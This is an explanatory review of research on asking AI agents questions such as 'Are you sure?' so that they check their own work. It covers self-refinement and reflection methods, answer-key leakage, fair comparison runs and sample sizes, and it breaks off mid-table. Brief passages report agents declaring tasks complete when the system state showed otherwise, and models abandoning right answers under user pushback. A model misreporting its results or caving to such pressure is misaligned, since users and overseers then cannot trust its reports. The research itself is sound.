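# Asking AI agents questions to make them check themselves: methods and evidence on task outcomes

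## What does it mean to give an agent questions from outside?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It chooses actions, calls tools such as a web search or a code runner, and reads the results until it marks the task as finished. Developers, users and sometimes a second model ask the agent questions while it works, such as "Are you sure?", "What could be wrong with this plan?" or "Does the result meet every requirement?" These questions are meant to make the agent notice mistakes it would otherwise miss. The practice is easy to try because it changes only the text the model reads.

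### The loop and its record

A language model on its own turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the engineers' term for the software around the model. The harness writes the prompts, carries out the model's tool calls, tracks the state of the work and then calls the model again. It usually adds an outside question as a few extra lines in the text for the next call.

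Suppose a website lets people log in with an empty password, and a coding agent has the job of fixing it. (The bug comes from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the company that makes the Claude models.) The harness passes on the bug report. The model asks to open the file that handles passwords, and the harness returns its contents. The model then requests an edit, then a test run, and so on until it writes that the bug is gone. The complete record of such a run is its trajectory, which Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, write as a sequence:

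$$\tau = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_n, o_n)$$

Each $a$ is an action, such as a call to the model or to a tool. Each $o$ is something the agent reads: the task, a file, an error message, a remark from the user. An outside question is extra text in one of the $o$'s, and it may change everything after it. To measure the question's effect, an experimenter needs to compare the run with an unprompted run, which uses the same model, task and tools but leaves out the question. A question can be added at many points in a long run. Upreti and colleagues mention a benchmark, TRIP-Bench, on which a single run can take more than 150 tool calls.

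The agent's closing message is part of the trajectory, but it doesn't establish whether the task succeeded. An agent that books flights may write that the flight is booked, but the outcome, as Anthropic defines it, is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the login bug, the outcome is whether the site now refuses empty passwords and everything that worked before still works. Van Duijn and colleagues describe agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise.

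### Monitoring without control

Psychologists call the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking metacognition. Most work on metacognition in language models borrows the account in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). It distinguishes an object-level, which does the work (memorising a list of words, say), from a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow back, which starts, continues or ends an action. A system can have either without the other, and Nelson and Narens called a meta-level that receives information but changes nothing "spylike".

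Control also fails when the monitoring it relies on is wrong. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students had unlimited time and were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it. They recalled 49% of the items on the test. A coding agent makes a similar mistake when it reports that a fix is finished after testing it with one bad password.

A question from outside prompts an agent to monitor its work, but the agent may not act on what it finds. For example, when asked "Is there a case your fix misses?", the agent may correctly answer that it has not handled requests with no password field, then close the task without fixing the bug.

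That gap shows up in experiments. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to rate their chance of success from 0 to 1, both before and after solving each problem. The models were more accurate on problems they rated higher, but they did not consistently spend more reasoning on those they had rated as doubtful. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models their own measured scores by subject area, then set them tasks they could answer alone or hand to a tool or a human reviewer. Showing models their scores did not significantly reduce how often they went ahead alone in a weak subject and got the answer wrong. When an external system used the scores to decide who did the work, that rate fell from 0.600 without any help to 0.143.

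Part of that fall follows from the definition, since handing work over never counts as a failure and a system that handed over everything would get a perfect score of zero. The drop is therefore evidence of fewer confident mistakes, but it is little evidence of how many tasks got done. The null result matters more for anyone hoping to help an agent with questions, because better information about its own weaknesses did not, by itself, change what the model did.

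### Sorting the questions

A question from outside comes from someone or something other than the model doing the task. Models also ask themselves such questions unprompted, for example by writing "wait, what if the field is missing?" in the middle of their reasoning. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, July 2026), a survey, describes this habit in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. It also covers methods that train models to reflect, such as fine-tuning them on reasoning that contains self-criticism. Training changes the model in every later run, whereas an outside question affects only the run in which it appears. A question that helps one model may be redundant for its successor if the successor's training already makes it check the same thing.

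Directives and reminders are closely related to questions but don't ask anything. A directive tells the agent what to do next ("run the full test suite"), and a reminder restates a goal or a rule. Researchers often use the broader term "reflection prompt" for any question or instruction that has a model examine its own reasoning or progress, and "critique prompt" for one that has it look specifically for faults. Liu and colleagues caution against equating this kind of simple reflection with metacognition, because much of it matches the psychological concept only loosely.

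Interventions differ in who supplies the question, when the agent receives it, whether it contains new information, and whether the agent must act on its answer. The login bug provides an example of an intervention at each of five moments.

| Moment | Question | Supplier | New information | What forces action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | "Which passwords must the login refuse?" | Developer, through fixed text in the harness | None | Nothing |
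| After a tool returns the password file | "Does this code fit your explanation of the bug?" | Developer, through fixed text in the harness | None beyond the file, which the agent reads anyway | Nothing |
| After the third identical edit | "What do your last three attempts have in common?" | A critic model, meaning a second model that watches the first | A hint that something is wrong | Nothing, unless the harness blocks a fourth identical edit |
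| When the agent reports that it is finished | "Does the fix cover a missing password field?" | User | A case absent from the bug report | The user can withhold approval |
| After a failed test | "Why did the missing-field test fail?" | Harness, automatically | The test result | The harness keeps the task open until the test passes |

Information is the easiest of these features to misjudge. "Are you sure?" contains no fact about the code, but if a user types it only when the code looks wrong, the question hints that there is a mistake. An experimenter who asks it only after wrong answers is in effect telling the model which answers are wrong. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without any new information about whether the answer is right. In the example of the failed test, the agent may recover because of the test result, and the question may add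 nothing. A useful comparison run without the question therefore has to include the same test result.

The timing of a question limits what it can correct. Before the work starts, the agent has a plan to improve but no code to check. By the time it has finished the code, it may have built forty steps on a bad early choice. According to Upreti and colleagues, loops of reflection and retrying usually revise one local answer and don't regulate the full run. An agent that answers the closing question about missing fields might tidy up the check it wrote without reconsidering whether it edited the right file.

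Given the results above, the feature that deserves the most attention is probably whether anything forces the agent to act. Cao and colleagues built a harness that acts on the model's ratings instead of leaving that to the model. They first fitted a small classifier on 100 separate problems, using the ratings and whether each answer was correct. In the test, the classifier used the model's two ratings to either accept an answer or trigger another attempt. If there were several attempts, a final step picked one. The harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 1,859 benchmark questions from 48.3% to 56.9% without changing the model. Having the model criticise and revise its own solution reached 52.4%. Extra attempts can't fully explain the gain, because combining four independent attempts reached only 53.7%, and it cost $1.42 per question compared with $0.78 for the harness. However, these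 were self-contained problems in science, coding and image reasoning, which are very different from an agent's run of a hundred tool calls, and the gain came from the ratings, retries and selection combined.

### Reasons to expect a benefit, and to doubt it

People who do complicated work well have habits for checking it, such as pausing to review their progress, testing a result before building on it, and arguing against the conclusion they favor. Often the hard part is remembering to check at the right time, and a question from outside serves as a reminder. Language models may be able to check their work but lack the habit, because they learn largely from written text, which tends to show the finished argument and leave out the checking behind it.

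*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta et al., 2025) offers support for this picture. The researchers listed 28 elements of reasoning and found nearly all of them in the models they studied, but the models differed from humans in when they used those elements and how they checked the results. Guidance modelled on the structure of successful reasoning raised the strongest models' accuracy by 9.7 percentage points on problems without a clear structure. That guidance provided much more than a question, since it laid out a whole course of reasoning, and the figure doesn't cover weaker models. Van Duijn and colleagues find it plausible that structured prompts work by connecting what a model already represents to what it does. They add that hardly anyone has tested this, and that the evidence from inside models comes from models without a harness.

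Questions can help an agent even if it monitors itself imperfectly. Nelson and Narens argued that such a system can still use what it finds to change its behaviour. A question is useful if the answers lead the agent to fix more mistakes than they cause.

There is reason to doubt an agent's check of its own work, because the model that made the error also does the checking. If the agent has misunderstood how the login code treats missing fields, it will judge its fix by the same misunderstanding, and any test it writes will probably miss the same problem. The text it reads when the question arrives also includes its earlier reasoning. Cao and colleagues' harness gives each new attempt the earlier answers and the model's stated doubts about them, but none of the earlier reasoning, because a full derivation tends to anchor the next attempt to the same mistakes.

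Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, argue that language models lack monitoring and control altogether and process whatever text they receive as though it were true. On that account, an agent asked to check its fix would treat its own earlier claims as evidence. The claim about monitoring looks too strong, since the ratings Cao and colleagues collected did carry information about correctness. The claim about control holds up better. Van Duijn and colleagues similarly find monitoring in language models detectable but limited, and the evidence for control "even thinner".

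The survey by Liu and colleagues reports conflicting evidence on how useful reflective prompts are in different settings. Some of the conflict seems to come from differences between models. The survey cites work by Advani in which reflection could harm reasoning models below roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, because they corrected some errors but introduced others. *Think²* (2026) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters and found that imposing the same metacognitive routine everywhere suited models with built-in reasoning but could burden those with ordinary instruction training. We can't infer much from either result about the far larger models that now run demanding agents.

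### Three outcomes

Whether a question helps also depends on which outcome a study measures. The plainest outcomes are errors and task success, such as whether the site with the login bug now refuses the bad requests. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate, so an agent that gives its fixes a 90% chance when 60% of them work is overconfident by 30 points. Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned objective, as when an agent sent to fix one login check ends up redesigning the account system. A question can change one of these without changing the others. For example, if "Are you sure?" lowers the agent's estimate from 90% to 60% and 60% of its fixes still work, the question has removed the overconfidence without improving task success.

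The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k independent attempts succeed, so pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing three attempts in a row.

Pass^3 can show an effect that pass^1 does not show. If an agent always solves one bug and never solves another, its pass^1 and pass^3 over the two bugs are both 50%. If a question then makes the agent reconsider everything, so that it solves each bug half the time, its pass^1 is still 50% but its pass^3 drops to 12.5%.

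## What did the first studies show, and what is a fair test?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published several methods in which a language model questions or criticises its own work, and most reported large gains. In 2023 a team led from Google DeepMind repeated some of the experiments without letting the models benefit from an answer key, and the gains disappeared. The models in these studies, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the flaws in the experiments are still easy to repeat.

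### Questions before the answer, criticism after it

Self-ask, which Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets a model to break a hard question into easier ones. The prompt contains a worked example in which the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. The model then follows the same pattern on a new question. The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better* gives the example "Who was the US president when superconductors were discovered?" GPT-3 failed when it answered directly and when it wrote out its reasoning in one go (chain-of-thought prompting). With self-ask, it first worked out when superconductors were discovered, then who was president at the time, and got the right answer. A search engine can also answer the follow-up questions in the model's place.

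*Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports that self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than chain-of-thought prompting on three benchmarks of multi-part questions. Self-ask doesn't check anything, because the model asks its questions before it has an answer. *SQuARE*, a 2025 method from Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues, also has the model write and answer several auxiliary questions before the main one.

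Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, put the questioning after the answer. The model writes a first answer $y_0$ to a task $x$. The same model then reads that answer with a prompt $p_{fb}$ that asks for feedback, and rewrites the answer with a prompt $p_{refine}$ that includes the feedback and all earlier drafts:

$$fb_t = M(p_{fb} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

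Here $M$ is the model and $\|$ means that one text follows another. The process runs for at most four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that uses a loop to add the numbers from 1 to N. It then gives the feedback that the loop is slow and a formula would work, and it uses the formula in the next draft.

Across seven tasks, Self-Refine raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains were very uneven. Evaluators' preference for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, and the share of programs it sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's score rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. When Madaan and colleagues let GPT-3.5 revise only its wrong answers, its score rose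 to 68.9%.

A model can easily detect that a reply is dull or that a sentence lacks a required word. A faulty step in a calculation is harder to spot because the text around it looks as orderly as a correct solution. Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine had failed to improve code or mathematics. In 94% of them, the feedback pointed to the wrong place or suggested the wrong fix. In the other 6%, the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

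### Reflection after a failure

Self-Refine revises a single piece of text. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, built a loop for agents that can attempt a whole task again:

1. The agent attempts the task and produces a trajectory.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, this is a fixed rule, a set of tests, another call to a model or a comparison with the correct answer.
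3. If the attempt failed, a model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong.
4. The note goes into the agent's memory, which holds the last one to three notes, and the agent starts again.

In one of the first studies, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated house. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk, and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote a note recording which desk the lamp was on, and its second attempt succeeded.

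Shinn and colleagues tested agents on 134 household tasks of this kind from the AlfWorld benchmark. The agent reflected if it had repeated an action with the same result more than three times or had taken more than 30 actions. In the comparison run, the agent restarted under the same conditions without reflecting, so both agents got extra attempts. The reflecting agent solved 130 tasks over 12 rounds of trials, an improvement of 22 percentage points. This is a better comparison than most from the period, but the score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is much more lenient than pass^k, where every attempt has to succeed.

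The results on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, are harder to interpret. The accuracy of GPT-4 with a search tool rose from 39% to 51% on 100 questions. But between attempts, the software compared the agent's answer with the correct one and let the agent try again only if its answer was wrong, so the agent could not replace a right answer with a wrong one.

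For programming tasks, the agent had no answer key and wrote its own tests. GPT-4's success rate rose from 80% to 91% on one set of Python problems (HumanEval) but fell from 80% to 77% on another (MBPP). The tests were much worse on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

Shinn and colleagues then tried the parts of the method separately on 50 hard programming problems in Rust. The model solved 60% on its own, 52% with reflection but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflection, and 68% with both. Reflection seems to have helped only when there was a test result to explain, although the drop and the gain were each just four problems. The method is still in use. For example, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) includes a Reflexion agent with a memory of three notes.

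Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, set out to learn which kind of reflection helps most. They gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions from ten exams in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Whenever a model got a question wrong, it wrote a reflection and tried again with one of eight kinds of help. GPT-4, which got 78.6% right at first, ended with these scores:

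| Agent | What the model reads before its second attempt | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Only that its first answer was wrong | 82.7% |
| Keywords | Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% |
| Advice | General advice | 84.0% |
| Instructions | Ordered steps for solving the problem | 84.9% |
| Explanation | Why it made the error | 87.6% |
| Solution | A worked solution | 92.5% |
| Composite | All of the reflections above | 93.2% |
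| Unredacted | The same, with the correct answer left visible | 97.1% |

All nine models improved with all eight kinds of self-reflection, and Renze and Guven concluded that self-reflection significantly improves problem-solving. Their design can't support that conclusion, because the model saw the correct answer while it wrote its reflection. Software then blanked out the answer, but a worked solution still leads to it, as Renze and Guven acknowledge.

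The Retry agent received no such hints, but it learned from its prompt that its answer was wrong, which is effectively an instruction to pick another. On a four-choice question, guessing among the other three options will be right a third of the time. GPT-4's Retry agent fixed 41 of its 214 wrong answers (19%), which it could have done by guessing, without reviewing its reasoning.

The scoring also made a loss impossible. Renze and Guven carried over every answer that was right the first time and added the ones that the second attempt fixed. For statistical significance they used McNemar's test, which suits this kind of data because it compares two results on the same question:

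$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of wrong answers that became right and $c$ is the number of right answers that became wrong. Since the agents never revisited a right answer, $c$ was always zero, and any agent that corrected more than a dozen answers would reach the reported significance level of p < 0.001. In real use, a developer who doesn't know which answers are wrong has to ask the agent to check the right ones too.

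### Taking away the answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already measured how much of the benefit came from the answer key. It used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and the 100 HotpotQA questions from *Reflexion*. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the software checked each answer against the key and stopped once an answer was correct. In the other, the model had to decide without a key whether to keep its answer.

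| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without it, round 1 | Revised without it, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
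| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

Every score rose with the answer key, but none rose without it. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. This didn't show in the results with the key, because the key kept right answers from being changed.

The review prompt's wording probably made some of these losses larger. In Huang and colleagues' GPT-3.5 examples, the model was told to "find problems with your answer", which presupposes that there are some. They also tried more neutral prompts on GPT-4-Turbo. With the gentlest one, accuracy fell by half a percentage point (one question out of 200) after two rounds on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. Llama 2, a weaker model, lost more than 20 points on each benchmark with the same prompt. The evidence is strong that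 these models didn't gain from reviewing their reasoning, but how much they lost depended on the model and the prompt.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, attributed models' failure to correct their own reasoning to difficulty finding the mistake. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions to simple puzzles, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The best model, GPT-4, identified that step (or correctly reported that there was none) only 53% of the time. Human annotators without special training agreed with one another almost perfectly on the four types of puzzle they marked.

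When Tyen and colleagues told the model PaLM 2 where its mistake was and had it continue from there, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. A question such as "What is wrong with this?" requires the model to find the mistake itself, which it does badly.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the literature up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where the model can check parts of the answer one by one. Correction did work when it used reliable outside information, such as the result of running code.

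### Other explanations for a gain

Suppose a developer has a coding agent answer the question "Is there a case your fix misses?" and the agent's success rate rises. This could happen in at least five ways even if the question didn't make the agent better at checking its work.

An experiment may leak which answers were wrong, and Reflexion's HotpotQA agents and those of Renze and Guven benefited from this. A harness can leak this information by asking the question only after failures, stopping once an answer is right, or using the official tests to pick the best of several drafts. To prevent this, the experimenter has to ask the question on every task, including those the agent has already solved, and grade only the final result.

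The original instructions may have been weak. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of the words from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt hadn't clearly told the model to use all the words, whereas the feedback prompt asked it to look for missing ones. When they added that requirement to the first prompt, a GPT-3.5 model reached 81.8% on its first attempt, and Self-Refine then lowered the score to 75.1%.

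A fair comparison also gives both sides the same tools and information. Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair if the model can use a search engine to correct its answer but not to write it. Likewise, if a question mentions missing password fields, the agent that isn't asked the question should get a bug report that mentions them.

An agent that checks itself may do better simply because it has done more work. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) groups Self-Refine with other methods that use more computation when answering. The simplest is self-consistency, from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), in which the model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) applied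 this to self-ask with a search engine. On one set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy rose from 69.3% with one run to 72.2% with five and 74.6% with fifteen. On some of the paper's other benchmarks, accuracy hardly changed.

Huang and colleagues made the same comparison for a method in which copies of a model debate one another's answers. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, higher than the 76.7% for a single answer but lower than the 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses.

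The researchers may have picked the wording that did best on the test tasks. After one round of review on CommonSenseQA, GPT-4-Turbo scored from 74.5% to 81.5% depending on which of three prompts Huang and colleagues used. Scores will differ by luck even when the wordings have no effect. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of 100 tasks and a researcher tries ten useless questions, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the wording on one set of tasks and measuring its effect on another.

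The developer may also have changed several things at once. Reflexion added tests, retries, a memory and written reflections, and only an experiment that removed some of these parts showed that reflection without tests did worse than adding nothing. Self-ask with a search engine combines new questions with new information. A developer who adds both the question and a rule that the agent must run the tests can learn that the combination works, but not whether the question was needed.

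### Comparison runs

Honest grading, equal instructions and a separate set of tasks for choosing the wording take care of three of these problems. The other two call for extra runs that match the questioned run in everything except one feature. For the agent that has just announced its fix to the login bug, they could look like this:

| Comparison run | What the agent gets at that moment | What a gain over this run rules out |
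|---|---|---|
| Unprompted run | Nothing; its work ends there | That the agent would have done as well anyway |
| Pause with no question | Another turn, with only the word "Continue" | That any extra turn would have helped |
| Irrelevant question | "Which naming style does this file use?" | That any question about the work would have helped |
| Repeated sampling at equal cost | Fresh attempts at the whole task, until the cost matches | That the money would have been better spent on trying again |

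Most early studies included only the unprompted run, but some approximated the others. Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT revise its programs without any feedback, which resembles the pause. This sped up 24.8% of the programs, compared with 23.9% for the first drafts, 26.0% for revisions with generic feedback and 27.5% for revisions with specific feedback. About a quarter of the total gain therefore came from revising without feedback.

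Tyen and colleagues used a control similar to an irrelevant question when they told PaLM 2 that its mistake was at a random location instead of the true one. The model still corrected between 5% and 22% of its wrong answers. On the word-sorting puzzles, it corrected 12% when given a random location and 24% when given the true one. Comparing only the true location with no revision would have made all the corrections made with the true location appear to come from the information about the mistake.

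Repeated sampling is the hardest of these runs to set up for an agent. The comparison has to count the text the model reads as well as the text it writes, since a question at the end of a long run makes the model process the entire trajectory again. The experimenter also needs a way to choose among the attempts. A majority vote works for short answers, and *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (2026) uses a vote over five samples as one of its baselines. But as Yoran and colleagues point out, there may be no majority when many different outputs are possible, and two coding agents will rarely write exactly the same fix. The experimenter could instead choose by the agents' own tests, since choosing by the official tests would again use the answer key.

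A question that does no better than repeated sampling can still be useful. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database can't make four attempts and keep the best one, so for such agents it is more relevant to compare the question with a pause and with an irrelevant question.

### How many tasks a test needs

Even a well-designed comparison can miss a real effect if it has too few tasks. Suppose a question truly raises an agent's success rate from 50% to 55%. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting this (statisticians call that chance the power of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 from the normal distribution. If each version of the agent works on its own random set of tasks, the number needed for each version is

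$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50\times0.50+0.55\times0.45)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

That is more than 3,100 tasks in total. The test needs this many because the two sets will differ in difficulty by chance, which can easily hide a five-point effect.

Giving both versions the same tasks removes much of that variation, since only the tasks on which they differ tell the experimenter anything. Suppose the question turns 10% of tasks from failure to success and 5% from success to failure. The net gain is again five points, and the outcome changes on 15% of tasks. The number of tasks is then

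$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15}+0.84\sqrt{0.15-0.05^2}\right)^2}{0.05^2} \approx 470$$

Many agent studies use around 100 tasks. Most of Reflexion's experiments used between 40 and 134, and Huang and colleagues left HotpotQA out of their analysis of changed answers because 100 questions might not give meaningful statistics. *ARBOR* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, still uses small test sets, three with 200 questions and one with 125.

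With 100 paired tasks, the experiment above would have only about a 25% chance of detecting the improvement. On average, ten tasks would flip to success and five to failure, giving a McNemar statistic of 1.67, below the 3.84 needed for significance. For a significant result with 15 flips, at least 12 would have to be to success, a gain of nine points instead of the average five. Small studies that report a significant gain will therefore tend to overstate it. Because small studies often miss real improvements, one that finds no effect doesn't show that the question is useless.

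The figure of 470 also assumes that an agent's results are fairly stable from one run to the next. If the agent's chance of success on every task were close to 50%, two runs would disagree on about half the tasks even without any question, and the paired test would again need nearly 1,600 tasks. An experimenter can check stability by running the agent twice on the same tasks without the question and counting how many outcomes change. If many do, running each task several times with and without the question and comparing the averages will recover some of the benefit of pairing.

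## Does asking "Are you sure?" repair more answers than it spoils?

Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer can lead a model to correct its wrong answers or to change right answers to wrong ones. Experiments on this mostly use single answers to quiz or exam questions, without tools or long tasks, so both effects are easy to count.

### The break-even rule

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy before the question, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that it then repairs, and $b$ the share of its right answers that it spoils. Wrong answers make up $1-a$ of the total, so repairs add $(1-a)r$ to the accuracy. Right answers make up $a$, so spoiled ones subtract $ab$. The net change is

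$$\Delta = (1-a)r - ab$$

Suppose that when asked "Are you sure?", a model repairs 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. If it starts at 50% accuracy, then out of 100 answers it repairs 7.5 and spoils 2.5, a gain of 5 percentage points. If it starts at 80%, it repairs 3 and spoils 4, a loss of 1 point. The rates are the same in both cases, but at 80% the model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil.

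Setting the change to zero gives the break-even accuracy, $a^* = r/(r+b)$, which is 75% in this example. Asking the question raises accuracy for a model that starts below this level and lowers it for one that starts above. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) and *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) both use this rule.

Zhang had 29 open models (models anyone can download) revise their answers without any new information. Llama-3.1-8B, working on school mathematics, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4%, yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points of accuracy and the larger one lost 1.1. The smaller model started with only 17% of its answers right, so it had few to spoil. The larger one started with 89% right, above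 its break-even accuracy of about 87%, the point where repaired and spoiled answers cancel out. Over the whole study, revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on the mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect.

As models become more accurate, it gets harder for "Are you sure?" to repair more answers than it spoils. At 95% accuracy there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so if the question spoils 1% of the right answers, it has to repair more than 19% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy.

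A question that makes a model change its answers can still lower its score. Suppose a model taking a four-choice exam selects 20% of its answers at random and switches each to one of the other three options, also at random. It spoils 20% of its right answers but repairs only 6.7% of its wrong ones, because two of the three other options are also wrong. Its break-even accuracy is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

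The rule is only a count of answers, so it always fits the data it comes from. It can predict a question's effect on new tasks only if $r$ and $b$ are similar there to what they were on the tasks where they were measured, and both vary a great deal with the model, the task and the way the experimenter asks.

### From FlipFlop to reasoning models

The best-known early test is the FlipFlop experiment in *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023). Ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, did seven classification tasks, such as deciding whether an argument contains a fallacy. A simulated user then challenged each answer in one of five ways. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy, which fits what Huang and colleagues found when they took away the answer key.

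The 46% covers all five challenges, and the plain question did much less damage than the other four suggest. After "Are you sure?" the models changed 27.3% of their answers and lost 8.1 points. After "I don't think so, are you sure?" they changed 57.3% and lost 22.9 points. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 46% to the plain question and so overstates that question's effect.

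After the plain question, the models in FlipFlop were more likely to change wrong answers (36.4%) than right ones (24.8%). Even if every changed wrong answer had become right, the question would have repaired more answers than it spoiled only if first-answer accuracy had been below about 59%. The models averaged 69%.

Somewhat newer models change their answers less often. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented, using 100 of each. After the follow-up "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer.", the models changed 4% to 11% of their verdicts, and accuracy fell in every model, by 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

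There were only two possible verdicts, so we can work out the number of repairs from the totals. OpenAI's o3 started at 73.5% accuracy and changed 17 of its 200 verdicts, 11 from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. It repaired 11% of its wrong verdicts and spoiled 7% of its right ones. At those rates, repairs and spoiled verdicts would balance at a starting accuracy of about 60%, well below o3's 73.5%.

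A net loss of five reviews could easily be luck. A real loss is more likely because all six models showed one, although they all judged the same reviews. The question also made every model call more reviews genuine, which looks more like falling back on a default verdict than reading more closely. People do only slightly better than chance on this task, so a model that reconsiders has little to check its verdict against. Having the models list three reasons for their verdict and three against it lowered scores even more, by 2 to 5 points. Despite the title, none of the models used tools or worked through a long task.

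The best evidence on reasoning models measures how often challenges spoil right answers, but not how often they repair wrong ones. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5, 700 multiple-choice questions. They then challenged each right answer with eight messages in random order, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and false claims of expertise. GPT-5.1 was right in 98.9% of its replies to these challenges, and Claude 4.5 in 86.3%.

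Li and colleagues classify 338 of 1,347 failures as self-doubt, in which a model gives up a right answer after simple questioning. This category combines "Are you sure?" with "I don't agree with you. Think again.", so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the neutral question. However, they report that "Are you sure?" alone almost never made GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, change its answer, while DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer moderately often.

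Several models had higher accuracy after the challenges than on their first answers, and Li and colleagues suggest that these models used the extra turns to recover from errors. The comparison can't support that, because first-answer accuracy covers all 700 questions, while accuracy after the challenges covers only those the model had already got right. Since the models were never asked to reconsider wrong answers, the study measures only how many right answers they spoiled.

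### What in the message moves the answer

A user who objects to an answer often suggests another one in the same breath. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then replayed the same conversations with different second messages from the user:

| The user's second message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers spoiled (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
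|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again, and to change its answer only if sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees, and asks it to answer again | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
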